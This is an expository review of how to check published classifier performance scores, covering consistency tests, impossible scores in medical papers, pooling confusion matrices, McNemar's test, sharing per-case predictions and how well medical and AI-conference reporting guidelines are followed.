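The same arithmetic supports Vandewiele and colleagues' finding that some near-perfect predictions of preterm birth came from oversampling before the split. Vandewiele and colleagues had to reimplement eleven studies to show this. Fazekas and Kovács used only the printed scores from one of those studies, by Acharya and colleagues (2017): an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733, averaged over five folds.

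The implied prevalence is

(0.9733 − 0.9447) / (0.9733 − 0.9139) = 0.0286 / 0.0594 = 0.48

The original data had 38 preterm births among 300 pregnancies, or 12.7%. At that prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 0.966. Acharya and colleagues say they oversampled the positives to 244, but it isn't clear whether they used the artificial cases only for training. With 244 positives and the original 262 negatives, prevalence is 48.2%, which is consistent with the published scores.

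This calculation is approximate because the scores are averages over folds. Fazekas and Kovács therefore ran the exact test on all 918 ways to divide the original cases into five folds, and none could produce the scores. With 244 positives, there are 2.6 million ways to divide the cases, and the 962nd one they tried could produce the scores.

That solution proves only that the scores are possible with 244 positives. It does not reconstruct the actual experiment, since one of its folds has 1 positive and 101 negatives and another has 100 positives and 1 negative, which random splitting would almost never produce. The case for oversampling rests on three findings taken together: the scores are impossible on the original data, they are consistent with the prevalence after oversampling, and Vandewiele and colleagues could reproduce such results only by making this mistake.

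### Skin lesions and other medical papers

Fazekas and Kovács tried the test in a field that nobody had audited this way, using the ten most-cited papers from a 2021 survey of programs that classify skin lesions. Three were unsuitable, for example because they gave too little detail. The other seven contained 139 sets of scores, of which 30 were inconsistent with the test data.

Most of the failures came from two papers. Two others had none, and three had 6 failures in 77 sets, which may be typing errors. But all 20 sets in Harangi (2018) failed, and some had an accuracy higher than both sensitivity and specificity. Fazekas and Kovács tested several innocent explanations, such as swapped columns or a different choice of negative class, and none made the scores fit.

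Four of the eight sets in a paper by Al-masni and colleagues (2020) failed too, but here the paper itself contained the explanation. The researchers had treated each class as positive in turn and averaged the scores, weighted by class size. For sensitivity, this average is

prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

which is just accuracy. The paper's "sensitivity" was therefore accuracy under another name, and readers couldn't compare it with the sensitivity in other papers. Fazekas and Kovács note that later researchers have nevertheless repeated scores from these two papers in their own comparisons.

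Lavazza and Morasca (2023), in *Common Problems With the Usage of F-Measure and Accuracy Metrics*, examined six medical papers more closely. Two included their confusion matrices. For the other four, Lavazza and Morasca reconstructed the matrix by solving equations based on the published scores, which gave each cell as a share of all cases.

| Task | What the matrices showed |
|---|---|
| Detecting breathing problems from newborns' cries | Extra features raised F1 by up to 10.3%, but MCC only from 0.48 to 0.50 |
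| Detecting Covid-19 from coughs | A rival classifier was tested at a very different prevalence |
| Predicting kidney disease | Some scores were impossible |
| Finding spinal cord injuries in medical records | The best method stayed the best, but the methods missed over 30% of cases |
| Detecting a stomach bacterium | The authors' conclusion held up |
| Detecting pneumonia in X-rays | Implied prevalence varied from 0.435 to 0.729 between methods |

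In the Covid-19 paper, Hemdan and colleagues (2022) compared their classifiers with those of Pahar and colleagues, who had used the same public collection of coughs. But 88.7% of the cases in Hemdan's matrices were positive, compared with about half in Pahar's. Calling every cough positive would give an accuracy of 0.887 on Hemdan's set and about 0.50 on Pahar's, so a difference in accuracy is weak evidence of which classifier is better. Lavazza and Morasca compare the two teams by MCC instead and find Pahar's slightly ahead. That comparison is also unreliable, because MCC depends on prevalence too.

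In their kidney-disease paper, Chittora and colleagues (2021) report a precision of 0.9705, a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 0.5317 for one classifier. A recall of 1 means there are no false negatives, so all the errors are false positives, which make up 1 − 0.5317 = 46.8% of the cases. A precision of 0.9705 requires about 33 true positives for each false positive, so true positives would make up more than 1,500% of the cases. Lavazza and Morasca found the same kind of contradiction in three of the paper's tables, for two of its methods. Chittora and colleagues had concluded that those two methods "did not give suitable results", a conclusion that may have resulted from the faulty numbers.

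The evidence from the pneumonia paper is less conclusive. Lavazza and Morasca consider the differences in prevalence too large for rounding to explain, and infer that the 20 methods were not all tested on comparable data. But they applied equations meant for a single confusion matrix to scores averaged over five folds. The linear programming test would give a firmer answer.

These results show that impossible scores can go uncorrected for years, even in papers with hundreds of citations. Neither group chose its papers at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such errors are in medical research.

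### What a failed or passed test proves

A failed test proves that the scores don't fit the set-up the tester assumed. The tester has to supply the class sizes, the folds and the averaging rule, often from a vague description, and if any of these is wrong, correct scores can fail the test. Fazekas and Kovács describe their test as free of false positives, which is true in the sense that the search makes no statistical guesses.

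A failed check doesn't identify the cause. A typing error, an unusual definition, a few excluded cases or an oversampled test set can each make scores inconsistent. Testers can narrow down the cause by trying other set-ups, as in the retinal and preterm-birth studies, but more than one may fit the scores. Shepperd and colleagues planned to contact the researchers whose papers they criticized, and urged others to check for errors with "civility and professionalism".

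A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. According to its documentation, mlscorecheck can't guarantee that researchers followed the procedure they described. Scores calculated correctly from a real matrix will always pass, even if the researchers trained the classifier on its test cases. The preterm-birth error was detectable only because the artificial cases changed the size of the test set. If the researchers had oversampled before the split but then removed the artificial cases from the test set, the scores would have passed despite the leakage, because the class sizes would have been right.

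Some inconsistencies also go undetected. In the 2024 journal version of *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács estimate that, for scores reported to four decimals, their tests have at least a 71% chance of detecting an inconsistency in the three medical applications they studied. The chance is lower with fewer decimals, because more matrices fit the scores, and with very large test sets. When an image contains hundreds of thousands of pixels, some whole-number count will fit almost any reported score, so the test can do little more than check the scores against each other and the stated prevalence.

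Papers that report only accuracy are almost impossible to check. If the test set has 200 cases, a reader can reject an accuracy of 0.893 because it would mean 178.6 correct predictions, but with 10,000 cases nearly any accuracy is possible. Adding AUC doesn't help, because it isn't calculated from a single confusion matrix. The method therefore works best on papers that report several metrics and their class sizes.

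Authors checking their own work don't face these limits, because they know the class sizes, the folds and how they averaged the results. Bowes and colleagues suggest that authors run the calculation before submitting a paper, and that reviewers run it before accepting one. A failed test would usually mean a mistake that the author can still easily correct.

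## What later researchers can do with published counts and predictions

Researchers who review a field can combine the four counts from several studies to estimate how well a family of classifiers works. If they also have each classifier's output for every test case, they can compare two classifiers on the same cases.

### Pooling counts from several studies

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of separate studies into one estimate. A meta-analysis of diagnostic studies usually starts from each study's TP, FN, FP and TN counts. The rates alone are not enough, because a sensitivity of 0.80 among 10 diseased patients should get less weight than the same sensitivity among 1,000.

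In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) review classifiers that listen to recordings of children's breathing. They obtained counts for six studies of wheeze detection:

| Year of study | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 64 | 31 | 38 | 102 | 0.674 | 0.729 |
| 2015 | 268 | 1 | 2 | 2,572 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
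| 2021 | 30 | 2 | 1 | 62 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
| 2022 | 83 | 20 | 5 | 179 | 0.806 | 0.973 |
| 2022 | 401 | 50 | 142 | 502 | 0.889 | 0.780 |
| 2023 | 38 | 9 | 8 | 46 | 0.809 | 0.852 |

The simplest method is to add up each column as if the six studies were one. This gives a sensitivity of 884 / 997 = 0.887 and a specificity of 3,463 / 3,659 = 0.946, with narrow Wilson intervals of 0.87 to 0.90 and 0.94 to 0.95. But the studies differ by far more than these intervals suggest, and the 2015 study alone supplies 70% of the recordings without a wheeze.

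Park and colleagues instead used the bivariate model, which Reitsma and colleagues described in 2005. The model first converts each rate to log odds. For the first of the 2022 studies, the log odds of sensitivity are ln(TP/FN) = ln(83/20) = 1.42, and the variance due to chance is about 1/TP + 1/FN = 0.062. The same formulas apply to specificity, with TN and FP in place of TP and FN.

The model then assumes that each study has its own true sensitivity and specificity, and that their log odds vary between studies according to a two-dimensional normal distribution:

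(ln(TP/FN), ln(TN/FP)) ~ N((μ₁, μ₂), T + S)

S holds the study's two chance variances. T describes how much the true values differ between studies, with a variance for each rate and a covariance between the two. Software estimates μ₁, μ₂ and T from all the studies together, then converts μ₁ and μ₂ back into a pooled sensitivity and specificity.

The covariance captures how the two rates often move in opposite directions. A study that used a low threshold will tend to have high sensitivity and low specificity, and averaging the two rates separately would ignore this link.

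For wheezing, the pooled sensitivity was 0.902 (95% interval 0.726 to 0.970) and the pooled specificity was 0.955 (95% interval 0.762 to 0.993). These estimates are close to those from the simple sums, but the intervals are about 6 times as wide for sensitivity and 16 times as wide for specificity.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. The model treats every recording as independent, but the 2,843 recordings in the 2015 study came from only 16 children. Six studies are also very few for estimating five parameters.

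### Reviews that lacked counts

When a paper didn't print its confusion matrix, Park and colleagues tried to rebuild it from the sample size and the published scores. They ended up with counts for 6 of the 7 wheeze studies, but only 7 of the 15 studies that detected any abnormal lung sound. Their pooled sensitivity of 0.907 and specificity of 0.877 for abnormal sounds therefore leave out more than half of those studies. If researchers with weaker results tend to report fewer scores, both figures are too high, and the 7 included studies can't show whether this happened.

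Two of the seven matrices contain exactly 389 abnormal and 1,040 normal recordings, and a third contains 389 and 1,000, a similarity that the rates alone would have hidden. The three teams probably tested on much the same recordings, since a public database from Shanghai was the basis for competitions in 2022 and 2023. The model nevertheless treats the three test sets as independent samples.

*Predicting breast cancer 5-year survival using machine learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews 31 studies without pooling their results. The stated reason is that the studies differed too much, but the review also lists insufficient information on the four confusion-matrix counts as a limitation. It could only report ranges, such as an accuracy of 0.510 to 0.971 and a sensitivity of 0.037 to 1.

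These ranges are hard to interpret because the share of survivors varied so much. Predicting survival for everyone would be 54% accurate on one study's data and 95% accurate on another's.

Li and colleagues didn't try to rebuild the matrices. They could probably have approximated them for many of the studies, since most reported sensitivity, specificity and class sizes. But pooling would still have been doubtful, because 18 of the 31 studies drew on the same American cancer registry. Three of them list the same 162,500 patients, with the same numbers of survivors and deaths.

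Another 2021 review, *Towards Multimodal Machine Learning Prediction of Individual Cognitive Evolution in Multiple Sclerosis* by Denissen, Chén and colleagues, asks researchers to publish the raw confusion matrix so that later reviews can combine results instead of only describing them. The lung-sound review still couldn't obtain counts for several studies published from 2022 to 2024.

### Research groups and algorithms in defect prediction

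Researchers can also pool results to answer questions that the original studies didn't address. In *Researcher Bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) investigated why published results on software defect prediction disagreed so much. They started with 47 studies, dropped five because they couldn't compute the confusion matrices, and calculated MCC for 600 results from the other 42. MCC ranged from −0.504 to 0.989, with a median of 0.305.

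They then used analysis of variance, which measures how much of the variation in scores is associated with each factor. If results varied between research groups but not within them, research group would explain 100% of the variation. They sorted the researchers into 23 groups by co-authorship and compared research group with three other factors, first separately and then in a combined model.

| Factor | Variation explained on its own | Variation explained in the combined model |
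|---|---|---|
| Research group | 31.01% | 31.0% |
| Data set | 31.00% | 11.2% |
| Type of input measurements | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| Type of classifier | 8.2% | 1.3% |

In the combined model, particular pairings of a group with a classifier or a data set explained another 7.6%, and 43.6% remained unexplained. Most of the original studies were designed to compare classifiers, yet the type of classifier explained the least. Shepperd, Bowes and Hall concluded: "It matters more who does the work than what is done." They suspected that groups differ in their skill with particular methods, and that researchers unintentionally favour some results over others.

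The figures in the last column depend on the order of the factors. Groups tend to reuse the same data sets, so some of the variation could belong to either factor, and the model assigns it to whichever comes first. Research group came first because it explained 0.01 percentage points more of the variation than data set when each was tested alone. If data set had come first, its share would have been the 31% it explained alone, and research group's share would have been smaller. Leaving research group out of the model reduced the explained variation by about 20 percentage points, which is a less arbitrary figure.

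Tantithamthavorn and colleagues raised this overlap as an objection in 2016. To remove the overlap, they looked only at results on data from Eclipse, a programming tool, and found a much weaker link between research group and performance. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) responded in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* that this discarded 79% of the results and left only seven groups. They repeated the analysis on a larger subset, the results on data from NASA software.

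| Subset | Results | Groups | Explained by research group | Explained by type of classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 126 | 7 | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| NASA | 351 | 14 | 21.2% | 4.9% |

The Eclipse figure is not good evidence of a group effect, although the reply lists it as statistically significant. Dividing 126 results into seven groups at random would explain 6 / 125 = 4.8% of the variation on average. The NASA figure is much stronger evidence, since 14 random groups would explain only about 3.7%. However, the NASA collection contains several data sets, and part of the 21.2% may arise because the groups used different ones. Prevalence also varied widely between data sets, and MCC depends on prevalence.

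So the results support a weaker claim than the original one. The research group was probably an important source of variation, but the combined model's ratio of more than 20 to 1 between research group and classifier doesn't appear in either subset.

In their reply, Shepperd and colleagues accept that research group is probably a proxy for other factors, such as expertise and preferred methods of analysis. These factors could include choices described in earlier sections, such as how a team sets its threshold or whether it tunes on the test set. Later researchers can use the counts to show that groups get different results, but they need a description of what each group did to find out why.

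The dispute also shows the value of sharing extracted results. Shepperd and colleagues had put their data online, so their critics could test the objection on the same 600 results instead of extracting them again from 42 papers.

### Two classifiers on the same test cases

Suppose one classifier classifies 890 of 1,000 test cases correctly and another gets 900 of the same cases right. Whether this is good evidence that the second is better depends on how often they disagree. The table shows two possibilities.

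| | Disagree on 10 cases | Disagree on 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 890 | 875 |
| Only the first right | 0 | 15 |
| Only the second right | 10 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 85 |
| McNemar's statistic | 10 | 2.5 |

McNemar's test ignores the cases that both classifiers got right or both got wrong, because these don't favour either one. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each of the remaining cases would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With b cases that only the first got right and c that only the second got right, the statistic is

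(b − c)² / (b + c)

This gives 10² / 10 = 10 for the first column and 10² / 40 = 2.5 for the second. Researchers usually treat values above 3.84 as statistically significant, because equally accurate classifiers would produce them only about 5% of the time. Ten coin tosses all land the same way about 0.2% of the time, while 40 tosses produce a split of 15 to 25 or a more uneven one about 15% of the time.

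The two accuracies are consistent with anywhere from 10 to 210 disagreements, so the statistic could range from 10 down to 0.48. It exceeds 3.84 only if there are 26 or fewer disagreements.

Confusion matrices sometimes narrow this range. If the first classifier is the one from the earlier example, with 20 false negatives and 90 false positives, and the second has 15 and 85, the full range remains possible. If the second instead has 0 and 100, the two must disagree on at least 20 diseased and 10 healthy patients. The statistic can then be at most 100 / 30 = 3.33, so a reader can tell from the matrices alone that the difference isn't significant.

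Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets gives a statistic of 0.53 however often the classifiers disagree, so it wouldn't show the strong evidence in the first column.

An author who tests both classifiers can print b and c directly. When the classifiers come from different papers, later researchers need a prediction file for each, with matching case numbers. They can then run the same test on only the diseased patients to compare sensitivity, or only the healthy ones to compare specificity. Like the confidence intervals, the test assumes that the cases are independent.

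### Publishing the result for every case

A prediction file can contain either the predicted classes alone or the scores used to assign them. The table shows what later researchers can do with each type of published data.

| Published | Compute other metrics at the same threshold | Try other thresholds | Compare classifiers case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No | No | No |
| Confusion matrix | Yes | No | No |
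| True and predicted classes for each case | Yes | No | Yes |
| True classes, scores and the threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Burnell and colleagues proposed in 2023 that authors release the result for every test case, with separate results for each run and split if they used cross-validation or tuned their settings. They also ask for the labels and any known features of each case, such as the skin type of a person in a photograph, so that others can look for patterns in the errors.

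One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. In another, a program for breast-cancer screening outperformed six radiologists overall but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital would want to know this before relying on the program alone. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Not a Number* (Burnell et al., 2022), makes the same point about a competition for AI agents, where agents with the same average score could succeed and fail on very different tasks.

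Breakdowns like these can also mislead. Someone who compares two equally good classifiers in 100 subgroups should expect about five significant differences by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the important features in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

Their article cites a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. More recent evidence of progress comes mainly from language models. HELM, a large benchmark that runs many language models on the same tests, publishes each model's result on every question. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these results to check the questions themselves.

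Researchers correlated models' results on each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with their scores on the rest of the exam. Stronger models should do better on a good question. One question had a correlation of 0.84, but another had −0.45, so models that did well elsewhere were more likely to get it wrong. A negative correlation could mean that the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous. Nobody could find such a question from the models' total scores.

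Jiang and colleagues have also launched OpenEval, a growing repository of results for individual questions. But they say leaderboards still don't release such results consistently, and they give no count to update the 4%. Their work concerns general-purpose language models, so it is weak evidence of any change in papers on medical or other specialized classifiers.

Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, told the Santa Fe Institute that changing publication practices can't do everything, because so much AI development now happens in industry. Burnell and colleagues suggest that companies release the same files whenever they announce evaluation results in a preprint or press release.

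### Patient privacy

A confusion matrix for 1,000 patients reveals almost nothing about any one of them. Denissen and colleagues think the same is true of a two-column file of true and predicted values, and they recommend publishing such a file when a model predicts a number instead of a class.

This is usually right if the file contains nothing else and its rows are in random order. But if the rows follow the order of a known patient list, the column of true classes reveals each person's diagnosis. Adding age, hospital and date of visit could also make some patients recognizable.

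Protecting patients' privacy conflicts with publishing some of the most useful information in a prediction file. Researchers need matching case numbers to run McNemar's test on classifiers from two papers, and patient details to check subgroups. As a compromise, the hospital that owns the data can give each patient a random number for every research team to use, and keep the key linking numbers to patients to itself.

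Where that is too risky, a repository can limit access to approved researchers who agree not to identify anyone. The hospital could also keep the files and run comparisons on request, releasing only b and c. Burnell and colleagues believe that authors could publish their results in most cases. Authors can still print a confusion matrix unless its groups are so small that a single count could identify someone.

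### Secret test labels

Some benchmark organizers keep the true classes of their test cases secret so that nobody can train or tune on them. Publishing a file that contains those classes would let people do both.

Publishing only whether each prediction was right, without the true classes, can still reveal the labels of a two-class benchmark. If the test images and the classifier are public, anyone can run the classifier and reverse the predictions marked wrong to recover every label. With a thousand classes, this would reveal the labels only for the images the classifier got right, but that could still be most of them.

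The organizers can avoid this by storing every team's predictions and doing the comparisons themselves. They could publish a confusion matrix for each team and the values of b and c for each pair, then release the full files when they retire the benchmark. Even these summaries can leak information if teams can make unlimited submissions, so the organizers would need to cap them. The objection doesn't apply to the many benchmarks whose test labels are already public.

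### File size and effort

A confusion matrix for 1,000 classes has a million cells, most of them zero. A sparse file lists only the nonzero cells, with one row for each giving the true class, predicted class and count. If a classifier gets 80% of 50,000 test images right, its 10,000 errors fill at most 10,000 cells and its correct predictions fill at most 1,000 more, so the file needs at most 11,000 rows.

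A prediction file for the same test has 50,000 rows, however many classes there are, and would usually be only a megabyte or two. Storing all 1,000 scores for every image would mean storing 50 million numbers, which is manageable for a repository but too many for a journal's supplementary table. Authors could store only the five highest scores for each image, but readers then couldn't calculate some metrics that depend on the full set.

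The effort of sharing predictions is a more serious objection than file size. Saving the true and predicted classes takes a line or two of code, but it takes more work to explain the classifier version, the threshold, the split and the meaning of the case numbers, and to keep the file available. Besides the lack of credit mentioned earlier, Burnell and colleagues note that some researchers fear others will use the files to publish a finding first.

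They suggest giving each file a permanent identifier so that other researchers can cite it, and having funders require its release. They weigh the author's effort against that of outsiders, who must otherwise run the evaluation again to get the individual results. Rerunning it can be expensive for a large language model, and may be impossible for a classifier whose authors never released the code or data.

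## What reporting guidelines require and whether authors follow them

A reporting guideline lists the facts that a particular kind of paper should contain. Authors who followed one closely would fill many of the gaps described in earlier sections, but only some guidelines require a confusion matrix. Several medical guidelines cover classifiers, and the leading AI conferences have their own checklists.

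### The matrix, the metrics and the data split

STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), first published in 2003 and updated in 2015, covers medical tests of every kind. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes reporting guidelines in health research, gives the current wording in *The STARD reporting checklist*. Item 23 requires a "cross tabulation of the index test results (or their distribution)" against the results of the reference standard. The index test is the test under study, and the reference standard is the method used to establish the true diagnosis. For a classifier that labels each patient positive or negative, this table is the confusion matrix. The words in brackets let authors instead show how the scores are distributed among diseased and healthy patients.

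Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) consulted more than 240 people to adapt STARD for AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They kept STARD's cross tabulation and added or changed 18 items. Under the new guideline, authors should also report the sizes of their training, validation, test and external data sets. Another new item covers whether the classifier's outputs are stored and available for evaluation, which is close to a request for a prediction file.

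*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. None of its 27 items mentions a confusion matrix. Authors must specify every performance measure they used and explain why they used it, and the examples given are discrimination (usually AUC), calibration and clinical utility. A paper could meet these requirements by reporting an AUC, a calibration plot and a net benefit, but readers couldn't work out the confusion matrix from them. At a threshold of 10%, the classifier in the running example has a net benefit of 80/1,000 − (90/1,000)/9 = 0.070, and a classifier with 81 true positives and 99 false positives would have the same net benefit. The omission may be deliberate, since Collins and Van Calster also worked on the review that advised against accuracy, F1 and MCC.

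TRIPOD+AI requires papers to report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, which gives readers the class sizes of the test set. If a paper also reports sensitivity and specificity to enough decimal places, readers can reconstruct the confusion matrix.

The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* is the most detailed of the four on data splits. In the current version, Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024) ask for the proportion of data in each part and the level at which the parts are separate, such as images or patients, and they want this information in the abstract too. They also discourage the ambiguous word "validation" in favour of "tuning", "internal testing" and "external testing". The titles of CLAIM's 44 items don't mention a confusion matrix, but one would fit under item 39, the failure analysis of misclassified cases.

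| Guideline | Confusion matrix | Metrics and uncertainty | Data splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD (2015) | Yes, or the distribution of results | Estimates with, for example, 95% intervals | No item |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Yes, or the distribution of results | Estimates with, for example, 95% intervals | Size and characteristics of each set |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | No item | All measures, with reasons and confidence intervals | How the data were used; participants and events in each analysis |
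| CLAIM (2024) | Not named in an item title; fits under failure analysis | Metrics, with measures of uncertainty | Proportions, and the level of separation |

None of the four guidelines prescribes a particular metric. STARD and STARD-AI use "diagnostic accuracy" for any measure of how well a test works, including sensitivity and AUC. In these guidelines, the "precision" of an estimate is the narrowness of its confidence interval, not the share of positive predictions that are correct.

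A paper could describe its split in full and still print "accuracy: 94%" without making clear whether the score was calculated on the test set or on all the data. None of the four checklists plainly requires authors to label every score with the data set it came from. TRIPOD+AI helps readers most, because they can compare the number of cases behind a score with the number in each analysis.

Researchers outside medicine can use *REFORMS*, whose items include how they selected their model, whether they kept training and test data separate, and how uncertain their results are.

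The items in the three newer medical guidelines were chosen by surveying experts. For TRIPOD+AI, 170 people completed the first survey and 200 the second, and a candidate item generally needed 70% of respondents to call it desirable or essential. The surveys are good evidence of what specialists want to see in a paper, but they don't show which items help readers catch errors.

### Who can enforce the rules

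Authors do not have to follow a reporting guideline until a journal, conference or regulator adopts it. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026) makes this point about STARD-AI and warns that the checklist's length could discourage authors from using it.

Journals have the most direct power over medical papers, because an editor can refuse to consider a submission without a completed checklist. The EQUATOR Network advises authors to attach one that shows where each item appears in the paper. CLAIM has an advantage here because Kahn, who co-wrote it, edits *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* and introduced the original version to the journal's readers in *Staking our CLAIM*.

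Editors still have to read the completed checklist. One team that studied sound recordings filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* and identified the table containing the cross tabulation, but left nine entries blank, including those for the planned sample size, the error analysis, and the availability of data and code. Some of these may not have applied to the study, but an editor can't tell which from the blanks. CLAIM now encourages authors to explain every item they mark "No" or "Not Applicable".

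*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the five leading AI conferences have introduced a mandatory checklist for everyone who submits a paper: NeurIPS in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI in 2021, and ICML in 2023. The fifth, ICLR, has invited an optional reproducibility statement since 2022. NeurIPS, IJCAI and ICML cover data splits in their checklists, but AAAI and ICLR don't cover them.

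### How well medical papers follow the guidelines

Reviews of papers from before 2020 found large gaps in reporting. *Reporting quality of studies using machine learning models for medical diagnosis* (Yusuf et al., 2020) examined 28 studies published from 2015 to 2018, none of which had used a reporting guideline. Even so, 24 of the 28 described where and when the researchers had found their patients, according to the appendix to *REFORMS*.

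The same appendix summarizes a 2022 review by Andaur Navarro and colleagues, who compared 152 prediction-model studies from 2018 and 2019 with the original TRIPOD guideline. Of these, 98% described their data source, 69% gave the criteria for including patients, and 29% explained how they handled missing values. In a 2023 paper, the group reported that 86 of 152 studies recommended using the model in clinical practice, and that 74 of those 86 articles contained no external validation.

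Better reporting can reveal a weak evaluation but can't fix it. Poldrack and colleagues (2020) looked at 100 brain-imaging studies that claimed to predict patients' outcomes and found that 45 offered only a training result as evidence. Labelling those scores "training data only" would have warned readers of this weakness.

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2025) provides the largest recent count of how many checklist items papers report. It combines earlier reviews that scored papers against the 2020 version of CLAIM, with item-by-item results for 421 studies. The median study reported 68% of the applicable items, and the middle half of the studies reported between 59% and 75%.

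The missing items included several that readers need to judge a classifier. At least half of the studies to which they applied left out:

- statistical measures of significance and uncertainty
- the precision of the accuracy estimates
- a failure analysis of misclassified cases
- the characteristics of patients in each part of the data

Compliance was higher in studies published after CLAIM than in earlier ones (p = 0.004), but CLAIM may not have caused much of the difference. The number of items reported per study did not rise significantly (p = 0.153). Compliance is that number divided by the number of applicable items, so part of the increase may come from reviewers marking more items as not applicable. Compliance also showed no upward trend after 2020, when authors should have been growing more familiar with the checklist.

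The scores are somewhat uncertain. At least two people assessed the papers in 28 of the 33 reviews that contributed overall scores, but only three of those 28 reviews measured how well the assessors agreed.

The search for this review ended in August 2024, four months after TRIPOD+AI appeared, so the review can't show whether the newest guidelines have changed reporting. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a small 2026 review of programs that look for disease around dental implants, suggests that some of the same gaps remain. Average compliance with CLAIM was 73.3%. No study described the patients in each part of its data or tested its program on external data, and few gave any measure of uncertainty.

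### Conference checklists and 56,800 papers

Coakley and colleagues studied change over a longer period and in far more papers. They collected 56,800 papers published at the five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and excluded the 8% that were purely theoretical. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, to record whether each remaining paper provided code, public data, data splits, pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental settings. They did not check for confusion matrices or confidence intervals.

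Documentation improved overall. The share of papers with at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%, and the share with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%. Descriptions of data splits improved more slowly. Across all five conferences, the fitted trend rose 2.2 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2018, but only 0.4 points a year from 2019 to 2024.

To test the language model, the researchers labelled 160 random papers by hand. On data splits, they report a precision of 83.02%, a recall of 80.00% and an accuracy of 87.50%. Only one confusion matrix for 160 papers fits these scores:

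| | Model found a split | Model found no split |
|---|---|---|
| **Paper describes its split** | TP = 44 | FN = 11 |
| **Paper doesn't** | FP = 9 | TN = 96 |

The paper attributes 60% of the errors to false negatives in which the authors hadn't used a validation set. That would be 12 of the 20 errors, but the reconstructed matrix contains only 11 false negatives.

The human labels in the matrix also give a rough estimate of how many papers describe their splits, at 55 of 160 (34%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 27% to 42%). *Show Your Work*, by Dodge, Card and colleagues, found a much higher share, 92%, among language-processing papers from 2018. But the five conferences also publish theoretical work and research on programs that learn in simulated environments, where there may be no labelled data to split, so the share among papers on classifiers is probably higher than 34%.

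Coakley and colleagues then asked whether reporting improved faster after a conference introduced a checklist. For each conference and each of the seven items, they fitted one trend line to the years before the checklist and another to the years after. The next table shows the results for data splits, in percentage points a year.

| Conference | Checklist introduced | Covers splits | Trend before | Trend after |
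|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2019 | Yes | +0.28 | +2.10 |
| AAAI | 2021 | No | +5.09 | −3.15 |
| IJCAI | 2021 | Yes | +3.91 | −2.24 |
| ICLR | 2022 (optional statement) | No | +0.01 | −3.27 |
| ICML | 2023 | Yes | −0.15 | −0.61 |

Only the NeurIPS trend became steeper. Across all seven items and five conferences, 15 of the 35 trends became steeper. If each trend were equally likely to become steeper or not, 15 or more would do so 84% of the time (p = 0.84), so this is not evidence that checklists sped up the improvement.

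Leaving out the trends for items that the conference's checklist didn't cover, which could have diluted a real effect, makes little difference. Of the 35 trends, 26 were for items that the checklists did cover, and 12 of those became steeper, as did 3 of the other 9.

### Why checklists may still have worked

The comparison of slopes could miss even a large effect. For example, the share of papers describing their splits might have been rising by 2 points a year and have reached 30% when a checklist was introduced. If the checklist raised the share to 60% in the first year and it then stayed there, the slope would have fallen from 2 to 0, and the analysis would show no improvement. Trends also have to flatten as they approach 100%, and 91% of papers already used public data by 2024.

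The test has little power. At least 23 of the 35 trends would have to become steeper for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If checklists gave each trend a 60% chance of becoming steeper, the result would be significant only about 30% of the time. The test also ignores the size of each change. The yearly rise in hardware reporting at NeurIPS went from 0.8 to 11.7 points, but this counts the same as the change from 1.35 to 1.62 points for public data at ICML. Some of the later trends are based on very few years, and those for ICML use only 2023 and 2024.

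There is also no unaffected group for comparison. Many researchers submit to several of these conferences, so habits they learned from the NeurIPS checklist could have improved their ICML papers before ICML had a checklist. Coakley and colleagues acknowledge that authors may also choose a conference partly because of its requirements.

Other errors could make checklists look more effective than they were. The language model recorded one 2022 NeurIPS paper as sharing its code because the checklist printed in the paper had a "Yes" beside the question about code, but the human labeller disagreed. If this happened often, some of the apparent improvement at NeurIPS would come from the printed checklists rather than from better reporting.

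The strongest evidence for an effect is in hardware reporting, which rose faster after the change at all five conferences. Even this evidence is mixed, because ICLR's optional guideline doesn't cover hardware. The results are consistent with either a substantial benefit or none.

The study also recorded only whether a paper described its data split, not whether it identified which part each score came from. So even a clear rise wouldn't show that readers can tell test results from validation results.

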